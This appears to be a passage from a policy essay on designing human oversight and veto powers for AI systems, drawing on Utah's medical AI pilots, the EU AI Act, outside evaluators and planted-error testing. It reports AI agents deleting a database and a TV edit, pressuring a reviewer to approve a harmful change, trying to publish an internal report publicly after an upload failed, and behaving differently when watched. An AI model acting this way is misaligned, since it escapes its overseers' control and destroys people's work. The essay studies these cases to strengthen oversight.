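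To move to the next stage, the company needs 95 percent agreement between the AI and the doctors, no serious adverse events, and the state's written approval. It's sensible to require evidence before reducing supervision, but the doctors may agree with the AI because it's good or because automation bias leads them to defer to it. The agreement rate would be much more convincing if the doctors chose a treatment before seeing the AI's choice.

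The doctors may not be entirely free to disagree, either. One member of the team overseeing the pilot, Zaid Fadul, is also Nolla's chief medical adviser. Every disagreement counts against the company's 95 percent target and could delay the pilot's next stage. Nothing suggests that this has influenced anyone's decisions, but a doctor with no ties to the company would find it easier to refuse.

An earlier Utah pilot, run by the company Doctronic, shows why it matters how disagreements are handled. Its AI renews existing prescriptions for 192 drugs for chronic conditions. According to Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*, doctors were to review its output in real time for the first 250 patients and after the fact for the next 1,000. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports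 that doctors agreed with 91 percent of the AI's recommendations to renew in the first five months.

When the first doctor did not approve a renewal and asked for more information, a second doctor reviewed the case. In 97 percent of cases, at least one of the two found the renewal appropriate, so the second doctor agreed with the AI in about two-thirds of the cases where the first had not. The second doctor may have been right, because doctors often disagree. But if second doctors reviewed only the cases the first had not approved, their reviews could only raise the approval rate. If they had also reviewed a sample of the approvals, they would probably have refused some.

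Doctors in these pilots have more real authority than most users of Claude Code. At the start they can block each prescription, and they have the training and time to judge it. But under the pilots' published plans, they lose that veto as evidence builds that the AI performs well.

Utah is now trying to define in law what counts as a real review. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) describes draft legislation that the state published on November 24, 2026. A review would count as "meaningful review" only if a licensed provider evaluated the particular output for the particular patient before the patient received it. The draft also lists five things that don't count. A system that diagnoses, treats or prescribes without such a review would fall into a separate category, so a company could no longer call its product supervised just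 because a doctor sees an occasional sample.

### What European law requires

The European Union has written a general duty of human oversight into its AI Act of 2024. Article 14 applies to "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness. Providers must design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. In particular, the overseer must be able to:

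- understand the system's abilities and limits, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly
- stay aware of the tendency to rely on its output too much
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar

Another article requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, two people must generally confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

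These duties do not apply yet. They were due to take effect on August 2, 2026, but the EU postponed them to December 2, 2027 for most high-risk uses, and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

Article 14 covers information and override powers well, and the rule on staffing covers competence. Neither sets a minimum time for a decision or expressly protects a person who often rejects the system's output. An employer could therefore give a trained employee an override button and a quota of 60 cases an hour. Regulators might reasonably find that this was not effective oversight, but they would have to work that out for themselves.

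### Green's objection to required oversight

A rule that requires a human overseer can do harm if the overseer can't do the job. Green (2022) makes this argument in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, which surveyed 41 policies. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Governments use algorithms for serious decisions, such as who receives a benefit, even though the algorithms make mistakes and may be unfair.
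2. Policies respond by requiring a person to review or be able to override the output.
3. Research shows that people are bad at this. They defer to wrong recommendations, and often override correct ones.
4. The requirement therefore doesn't fix the algorithm's faults, but makes it look safe enough to use.
5. When something goes wrong, the agency and the company that built the system can blame the person who was supposed to catch it.

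Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all and to provide evidence that people can oversee it as proposed. The public could then review both before the agency was allowed to go ahead.

The third step is the weakest, because people's performance varies widely by task. Specialists in 1992 got better prices for most of the orders they held back, and Claude Code's users reject plans far more often than commands. A defender of required oversight can argue that the law should demand better conditions for overseers, as Article 14 partly does, instead of abandoning human oversight. Green's proposal allows for this, but it requires anyone who wants to rely on a human check to show that it works.

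Crootof, Kaminski and Price offer another reply in *Humans in the Loop* (2023), arguing that people in such systems do more than correct errors. A person may, for example, slow a process down or give someone affected by a decision a human being to deal with. This is true, and it is a reason to have a person present, but it doesn't show that the decision can be trusted or answer the complaint that the person's presence makes a faulty system look safe.

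A third reply is that a poor check may be better than none. That holds only if the algorithm would be used anyway. If a legislature allows the algorithm because of the promise of human review, the comparison should be with not using it.

Utah's pilots partly support both sides. Fadul told ASCO that people are right to worry about medical AI that nobody can control, and that the Nolla programme "was built to be the opposite". By the last stage, doctors will not look at most of its prescriptions, so Fadul's reassurance will rest mainly on the system's built-in limits and its record. But the state requires evidence at each stage, which is close to what Green asks for.

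Utah has also partly addressed who is to blame when the AI causes harm. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) bars Nolla from using its terms of service to limit its liability for harm caused by the AI's output, and from implying that the state endorses its product. But the agreement can't settle how federal law applies. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO that it was unclear whether the system counted as a medical device that needed federal review.

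### Outside overseers who can see and speak

Someone outside the company may find it easier to refuse, but often has less power to enforce a refusal. On April 20, 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) wrote to the state about the Doctronic pilot and complained that it had learned of the agreement only after it was made. The board strongly recommended suspending the pilot, according to Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State’s Regulatory Sandbox Program*. Eleven of its 14 members signed the letter. The Utah Department of Commerce replied a day later in *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), and the pilot continued.

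The board was competent to judge and free to object, but it could do no more than object. Its letter may still have had some effect, since ASCO reports that Nolla worked with the board before its own launch in the autumn.

The companies that build the most advanced models have recently let outsiders watch them from within. In October 2026 Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, had access much like an employee's. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named METR and three other organisations: Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Their powers compare with those of public bodies as follows:

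| Overseer | See | Speak | Stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utah's medical board, on Doctronic | Learned of the agreement afterwards | Yes | No, could only recommend it |
| METR at Anthropic | Access like an employee's | Yes; Anthropic can't veto reports but can require narrow redactions | No |
| OpenAI's four assessors | Within an agreed scope | Yes; OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays | No |
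| California, on Waymo's driverless cars | What happens on public roads | Yes | Yes |

METR's staff have better information than almost any earlier outside overseer. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. As they do, METR's access becomes more valuable but may also reveal less.

METR soon used its right to speak, publishing an estimate on November 5 that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It also said that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster, so readers could not check much of the reasoning behind METR's conclusion.

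Five days later Anthropic said it had reached the threshold its safety policy sets for AI-accelerated progress. The timing suggests outside scrutiny may have mattered, but the company said it based this judgment on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current ones. METR can make such a threshold harder to ignore, but it can't decide whether the company has crossed it or what should happen next.

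Anthropic compared METR's staff to examiners who work inside a bank. They have similar access but not the same authority. A bank examiner works for a regulator that can order the bank to stop an unsafe practice, while METR can only report what it finds. METR's access also depends on agreements with the companies it assesses. That could make an assessor reluctant to criticise them, although METR's November reports show no sign of it.

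### An order that stopped the cars

California used a much stronger power on November 11, 2026, when it barred Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, from running driverless cars on the state's freeways. Several of the cars had entered a stretch closed for construction, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said that nobody was hurt and there were no collisions. The order led Waymo to pause driverless freeway trips across the country.

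Waymo couldn't get around the order the way traders can get around a pause on the New York Stock Exchange alone, because its cars can't use a California freeway under another authority's rules. The state also didn't need to react as quickly as a driver. It waited until it had seen a pattern of failures and then stopped a whole class of trips, which gave the company time to find the cause. Nobody was hurt this time, but this kind of power works only after something has gone wrong.

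The order was also limited. Waymo's cars kept running on city streets, where they gave more than half a million rides a week, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026). A narrow order is easier to issue than a complete ban because it does less harm if it is a mistake.

The case against the order is that Waymo's cars seem to be safer than human drivers. The company's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles found 82 percent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had. If passengers switched to ordinary cars on the freeway, the order could have led to more injuries. But an average over all those miles is little help in judging how the cars behave at a closed road with police in front of them, and a regulator can recognize a specific failure without driving better than the machine.

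## Designing an AI oversight role that keeps its authority

California could stop Waymo's driverless cars because the state decides who may use its freeways. Few people who supervise AI systems already have a power like that, so someone has to design one. The exchanges' record is a useful guide, although AI agents differ from trading systems in ways that affect the design.

### Where the comparison with exchanges breaks down

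The comparison with exchanges works best for the supervisors. Claude Code's users, like specialists on the New York Stock Exchange, faced more decisions than they could consider and approved most of them. Research on AI oversight has identified similar conditions for real authority. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) cites four requirements for an effective overseer: the power to change the outcome, enough knowledge of the system, self-control and suitable intentions. A specialist could meet all four and still be too slow for a computer that traded in under a second, so an overseer also needs enough time to decide.

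The comparison between exchange supervisors and AI supervisors is weaker for the work they supervise. An exchange can check an opening price against trades made a few minutes later. A legal memo or a new piece of software has no such benchmark, and its faults may appear after months or never. Its supervisor may not find out which of their decisions were right, which makes it harder to learn from practice.

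Exchanges can also cancel bad trades, at a cost to somebody, but some actions an AI agent takes can't be undone. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* describes an agent that had access to a production server and wiped a finished season.

An AI system may behave differently when it detects that someone is watching, so good conduct in a test is weaker evidence than it would be for order-matching software. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, 2026) examines how AI systems may become harder to audit before release, monitor in use and investigate after an incident. Unlike a matching engine, an AI agent may also try to influence the person who approves its work. *A human in the loop depends on what the human is shown* (Neely, 2026) recounts a case from the UK AI Security Institute's testing in which an agent pressed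 someone to approve a harmful change, and a human reviewer caught it.

Finally, exchanges had to file their rule changes with a regulator. The New York Stock Exchange, for example, needed the SEC's approval to make its wider limits for electronic auctions permanent. An AI company usually needs no one's approval to change when its product asks for permission. Anthropic gave a week's notice before it began making auto mode Claude Code's default.

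### A pause first, then a person

The agent in Mallett (2026), *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database*, deleted the database in nine seconds. Nobody can read a warning, understand it and find the stop button in that time. Software should therefore pause the agent when it does something unusual, and a person should decide whether it may restart. If nobody answers, the agent stays paused, so a sleeping or overworked supervisor only delays the work. At the London Metal Exchange, by contrast, trading carried on one night while the managers were asleep.

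A pause also stops legitimate work, sometimes halfway through. An agent stopped after moving half of a company's customer records to a new system may leave both systems unusable. The EU's AI Act requires a stop that halts a system "in a safe state", which for this agent might mean finishing the current batch or undoing it. A more serious problem is that frequent pauses would teach people to press "restart" as automatically as they once pressed "approve". Requiring them to state what set off the pause would help, but fixing a trigger that is usually wrong would help more. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, goes further. Its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) advises that a system that needs frequent human intervention to avoid harm should not be used until someone has fixed it.

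A stop also has to cover every route to the same result. Traders could get around a pause on the New York Stock Exchange by trading elsewhere, and an agent can do something similar without bad intent. In one case inside Anthropic, an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive, then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. Auto mode blocked the attempt. If a person had refused only the first upload, that would not have kept the report off the public site.

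The most reliable way to close every route is to withdraw the passwords and access keys of the agent and any other agents it has started. This works only if the agent has no copies of keys elsewhere, so all its actions should pass through one gateway that the company controls. The gateway slows the work down a little, and a fault in it stops everything. Probably no one can list all the routes open to an agent that does general office work, either. A company can instead allow only approved routes, which is safer but gives up some of the flexibility that made the agent worth using.

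### Hard limits for gross errors

Some actions are so extreme that no one needs to judge them individually. In another case inside Anthropic, an agent tried to kill processes across about 2,000 pods (small units of running software) and queued deletions that would have removed hundreds of processors from running training jobs. A limit on how many pods an agent can shut down at once would stop this without a human or machine having to work out what the agent was trying to do. A company could set similar limits on money spent, records deleted or messages sent.

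Hard limits occasionally block a large but legitimate action. They can also miss many harmful actions by an AI agent because those actions are small. A single email, for example, can leak a trade secret. Trading firms mostly did not have this problem, since every order has a price and a size that can be limited. Hard limits therefore can't be the main safeguard for open-ended work, but they protect against the largest mistakes with little downside.

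Who can lift a limit matters as much as where it is set. Claude Code has "hard denies", categories such as sending a user's secrets to an outside address, which auto mode is designed never to approve. But the user can switch out of auto mode or run the command themselves. This is reasonable for someone working on their own computer, who bears most of the risk. In a company that holds other people's data, someone other than the person who wants to run the command should have to lift the limit.

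### Decisions where people know something separate

People add most when they have information the machine lacks. Suppose an agent proposes refunding a customer £5,000. The account manager may know from a phone call that the customer has already agreed to accept £2,000, and no record of the call exists. A general reviewer who sees only the file the agent saw has much less to add.

Two theoretical papers support this division of work. In *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), the choice between an AI system alone, a person alone and a person with AI assistance depends on how precise the AI is and how much its information overlaps with the person's. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) proves that the more a person's errors correlate with an AI's, the better the AI or the worse the person has to be before taking the AI's signal into account is sure to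 help.

The company has to find out which decisions these are, and the answer will change. Once AI systems can read the notes of every phone call, the account manager's advantage in the refund case largely disappears. The set of reserved decisions should shrink when people no longer have separate information, because it would be worse to keep a reviewer whose approval no longer adds anything. Reviewers also need some information that doesn't come through the agent, such as direct access to the customer's file, because an agent's summary may leave out the fact that would make them refuse.

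A common proposal is to make reviewers form their own opinion before they see the machine's. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends this, and also recommends that reviewers give written reasons whether they agree or disagree. But a randomised trial in *npj Digital Medicine*, described by Neely (2026) in *A human in the loop is not a control*, gives reason to doubt that this helps. Forty-eight physicians classified heart sounds with the help of an AI system. As the researchers lowered the system's accuracy in stages from 90 percent to 60, 50 and finally zero, the physicians' accuracy fell from about 81 to about 58 percent. In the last stage, physicians who had to commit to an answer first got 52 percent right, compared with 65 percent for those who saw the AI's answer first.

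The trial was small, more than a third of the participants were still in training, and few real systems fail so completely. Even so, its result is a reason not to rely on this technique to improve decisions. Recording the reviewer's independent first answer is still useful because it shows how often the reviewer really agreed with the machine.

More worrying, only 6 of the 48 physicians volunteered that the system had got worse, and only 18 said so when asked. People who judge one case at a time can easily miss a decline that is obvious in the totals. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, distinguish real-time oversight of single outputs from "systemic" oversight, in which someone watches results over days or weeks and can have the system redesigned or retrained. A company with only real-time oversight could approve thousands of outputs from a failing system.

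### The person on duty

A veto that must work around the clock needs someone always on duty who can use it without first waking a manager. Staffing one post at all hours takes 21 eight-hour shifts a week. At five shifts per person, that is 4.2 people before holidays and sickness, so realistically five or six. If this is too expensive for a small company, it could let its agents do risky work only when someone is on duty. The London Metal Exchange kept its nickel market closed during Asian hours for a year after its crisis.

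The overseer may have little to do on most nights, which is bad for both attention and skill. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that extended use of AI agents wears down the abilities that oversight depends on, and that developers and employers should treat overseers' needs as seriously as the agents' capabilities. The EDPS recommends regularly testing operators' decisions without the automated system and rotating operators between tasks.

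In practice, each overseer could spend a few hours a week doing the work without AI and do a monthly drill in which they have to stop a simulated agent. This takes paid time and slows some work. Drills can also prepare people only for the failures their designers thought to include, as airline pilots found when their instruments failed in unfamiliar ways. Real incidents from other companies, with the outcome hidden, would make better drills than a fixed set of exercises that everyone soon learns.

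### Independence from the people who want speed

A stop costs money at once, while the harm it prevents may never be visible. An overseer whose bonus is set by the head of sales therefore has a reason to avoid ordering one. Gaube and colleagues warn about productivity targets that reward people for accepting AI outputs quickly. The Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data protection regulator, says in *Human review* that reviewers should be independent, have a manageable caseload and be able to influence senior decisions, and that their job descriptions and reporting lines should reflect this. The EDPS asks that overseers have a formal power to "stop the line" without fear of reprisal.

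But independence can make overseers too cautious. If they are blamed only for the harmful actions they let through, they will stop far too many actions. An employer can counter this by including needless stops in their assessments, as long as it doesn't count speed. Independent overseers may also know less about the work than the people who depend on it, unless the employer recruits people who used to do that work, as the New York Stock Exchange did.

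People who want speed will also want looser limits. The simplest protection is to let the company tighten a limit immediately but require outside approval and published supporting data to loosen one. Outside approval mattered at least once on the exchange, when the SEC's questions led to a tighter limit for electronic reopenings.

AI companies could fairly object that they update their systems far more often than an exchange rewrites its rules, so a review lasting months would leave old limits on new systems. Attackers could also use published thresholds to learn how much they can do without setting off an alarm. An outside body could see the exact thresholds in confidence while the public sees the error rates. It could also approve a range in advance so that small changes don't need a new review. It would still rely on the company for most of its data, which is the weakest part of the arrangement.

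### Five reviewers and 10,000 actions

Most designs leave some actions for people to check, but reviewers may have time for only a small share of all actions. Suppose a company's agents take 10,000 significant actions a day, and five reviewers work eight hours each, spending two minutes on each action they check. Each reviewer can check 240 actions a day, so the five can check 1,200, or 12 percent. Checking everything would take 42 reviewers.

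Even 12 percent is optimistic, because nobody can concentrate on such work for eight hours without a break. Security staff at the airport described below usually spent about 20 minutes at the X-ray screen before moving to another position. If the reviewers spent half of each shift on other duties, they would cover 6 percent.

Suppose also that the reviewers notice 60 percent of the harmful actions they see. If the company picks the 1,200 actions at random, the reviewers will stop about 7 percent of all harmful actions (12 percent of 60 percent). If software instead flags 1,000 suspicious actions that include 80 percent of the harmful ones, reviewers who check all 1,000 will stop 48 percent. So choosing what to check matters much more than moderately improving the reviewers' attention.

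They should spend the remaining 200 checks on a random sample of actions the software did not flag. These checks will directly prevent very little harm, but they can reveal a type of error the software misses. If 1 percent of unflagged actions share a fault, the reviewers have about a 70 percent chance of catching at least one on the first day. The New York Stock Exchange's analysts had no such sample when their alarm ignored nearly all the orders specialists could have abused.

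*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) found a similar advantage in a simulation of reviews in SNAP, the American food aid programme. It compared reviewing only the cases that AI flagged with a combination of flagged cases and ordinary reviews, and counted how many jurisdictions would reach a target for payment errors:

| Share of detectable errors that the AI flags | Flagged cases only | Flagged cases and ordinary reviews |
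|---|---|---|
| 60% | 17 | 25 |
| 100% | 21 | 27 |

The combined method did better with AI that missed 40 percent of detectable errors than the other method did with AI that missed none, because ordinary reviews don't depend on the AI noticing anything. That reason applies beyond the simulation, though the results themselves depend on its assumptions.

### Planting errors to test a veto

The company can measure the 60 percent detection rate in this example by planting known errors in the reviewers' normal work. It can't get this figure from override rates. If the reviewers refuse 30 of 50 planted actions that look harmful, the detection rate is 60 percent. With only 50 trials, chance could shift that figure considerably. The standard error is the square root of 0.6 × 0.4 / 50, or about 7 percentage points, and doubling it gives a rough 95 percent range of 46 to 74 percent. Narrowing the range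 to 5 points on either side would take about 370 planted errors.

Airports have done this for many years. Their X-ray machines project stored images of guns, knives and bombs onto pictures of passengers' bags and record whether the security officer notices. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed about 1.2 million of these images, shown to 728 officers at one European airport over four years.

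The airport also sent people through with real prohibited items, and officers who did well on the projected images were more likely to find these too, which suggests that such tests measure real detection ability. But the officers found 79 percent of the real items, a smaller share than they found of the projected images. Planted errors are therefore better for comparing people or periods than for estimating how many real errors get through.

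These scores are also less precise about individuals than a manager might assume. Each officer had to see about 100 planted images before the scores could separate good officers from weak ones with the minimum reliability that psychologists recommend. The recommended standard is higher if the score has consequences, such as compulsory retraining. Meeting it took an average of 214 images, and reaching the best level took 481. The airport planted an image in 2.9 percent of bags. At that rate, a reviewer who checks 240 actions a day would see about seven planted errors daily and would need roughly three weeks to see 100 and three months to see 481. A company could judge its team as a whole much sooner.

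The tests also become less reliable over time. The average score at the airport rose over the four years, perhaps because officers improved or because they learned to recognise the images. By the last six months, nearly everyone scored so well that a test needed 189 images to reach the minimum reliability. Buser and colleagues advise replacing the easy images when the average score approaches 90 percent.

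Errors planted in AI work to test reviewers should include omissions as well as inserted mistakes. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave them to AI reviewing systems. The best system caught 71, and all of them together caught 93. The seven that every system missed were all omissions, which Litvak had created by deleting information. Human reviewers may miss different kinds of errors, but a test made up only of inserted mistakes would not show whether they miss omissions.

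Reviewers should also believe that the planted errors come from the AI. Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* describes an experiment with more than 1,300 teachers, who were less likely to correct an unfairly harsh grade if they thought an AI system, rather than a person, had given it. A test that presented its errors as a colleague's work would probably overstate how well reviewers correct the AI's errors.

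A veto works only if the reviewer detects the error and the refusal takes effect, so the test should continue after the reviewer refuses. The company should record whether the action stopped on every route, how long that took, and whether a manager reversed the refusal. A reviewer who spots every planted error still has no authority if managers overrule each refusal. The company should also plant unusual but harmless actions to measure how often reviewers refuse good work. All of these tests must run on copies, so that a missed error does no damage.

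European regulators have begun to recommend such tests. The EDPS's checklist includes regularly planting anomalies, recording how accurately and quickly operators respond, and auditing a fixed share of decisions, for example 10 percent. It also recommends reviewing the oversight procedure whenever the system changes, since an update can make the operators' training obsolete. The ICO suggests "mystery shopping", in which reviewers receive deliberately misleading information. However, the EDPS wrote its checklist for self-assessment, and the ICO lists mystery shopping only as an option.

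In *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025) explain why regulators may prefer simple checklists. Anyone can confirm that a stop button exists and that staff have had training, while a proper experiment takes expertise and money, its results may not apply to another workplace, and it may need repeating after each update. They suggest using experiments where a checklist doesn't give a clear answer. That seems too lenient for high-stakes work, because Citigroup's European desk would have passed a checklist that required only warnings and hard blocks.

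### When the reviewer is worse than the machine

Some critics argue that human vetoes now do harm. The bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel and three co-authors wrote in *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* (*JAMA*, 2026) that AI alone is likely to become better than AI with a doctor at medicine's cognitive tasks. They rely partly on a 2024 analysis of 106 experiments, according to Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026). In that analysis, combining people and AI improved results where people were better than the AI, but produced worse results than the AI alone where the AI was better.

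Two of the co-authors have a financial interest, since one runs an AI health company and the other has invested in it and in OpenAI. They also acknowledge that most of their evidence comes from simulated cases. John Whyte, the American Medical Association's chief executive, told Axios that doctors have to be in the loop and asked whether anyone with chest pain would want a language model to treat them (*Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*, 2026). His argument is about what patients want and doesn't address the evidence about accuracy.

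The critics are probably right about routine decisions where the supervisor has no separate information. But the power to pause an action and have someone investigate is different from the power to substitute one's own answer, and it can be worth giving even to a fairly poor judge.

Suppose that 12 of the 1,200 actions in the earlier example are harmful, and that reviewers refuse 60 percent of those and 5 percent of the harmless ones. On an average day they stop about 7 harmful actions and 59 harmless ones, or about eight needless stops for each useful one. If each needless stop takes ten minutes of someone's time, a useful stop has to prevent harm that outweighs about 80 minutes of lost time plus its share of the reviewers' wages. Preventing the loss of a customer database easily meets that standard, but catching a badly worded email may not.

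The planted tests provide the figures for this calculation, so a company can measure whether its reviewers help instead of guessing. If the reviewers don't help, the company should remove them from the decision they review, say that it has done so, and spend the money on better limits or more sampling.

### Competition from companies without a veto

A company that keeps a human veto may lose business to one that does not. Anthropic reports that among its team and enterprise customers, people who use auto mode complete about 25 percent more code changes than those who don't. Part of that gap may exist because busier programmers choose auto mode, but few companies would ignore even half of it. The New York Stock Exchange faced the same pressure when it loosened the price limits that, when reached, brought in a person.

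This pressure is stronger for some kinds of veto than for others. Approving each action slows work down a great deal, and it performed worst of the forms of oversight in Anthropic's own test. Hard limits and automatic pauses cause almost no delay on an ordinary day, because they act only when something unusual happens. Checking a sample of completed work causes no delay at all. A company can therefore drop much of the action-by-action approval without giving up the powers that matter most.

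The remaining costs, such as night staff and independent overseers, are harder to justify when a rival is cheaper. On the stock exchanges, the answer was a trading pause that applied to every venue, so no exchange lost orders by observing it. A common rule for AI could work the same way among the companies it covers. It would be less complete, because American stock exchanges all answer to one regulator, while AI companies compete across borders and a customer may be able to switch to a foreign system in minutes. A government can reduce this problem by applying the rule to anyone who uses the system in its territory as well as to the company that builds it, as the EU does.

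A vague common rule might make things worse. Langer and colleagues note that without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could count as compliant, so the company with the least oversight would have the lowest costs and the same certificate as everyone else. A rule that set a minimum detection rate and a maximum time to stop would be harder to satisfy with paperwork alone. Companies would then have a reason to plant easy errors, so an outside examiner would have to choose the errors and keep them secret until the test.
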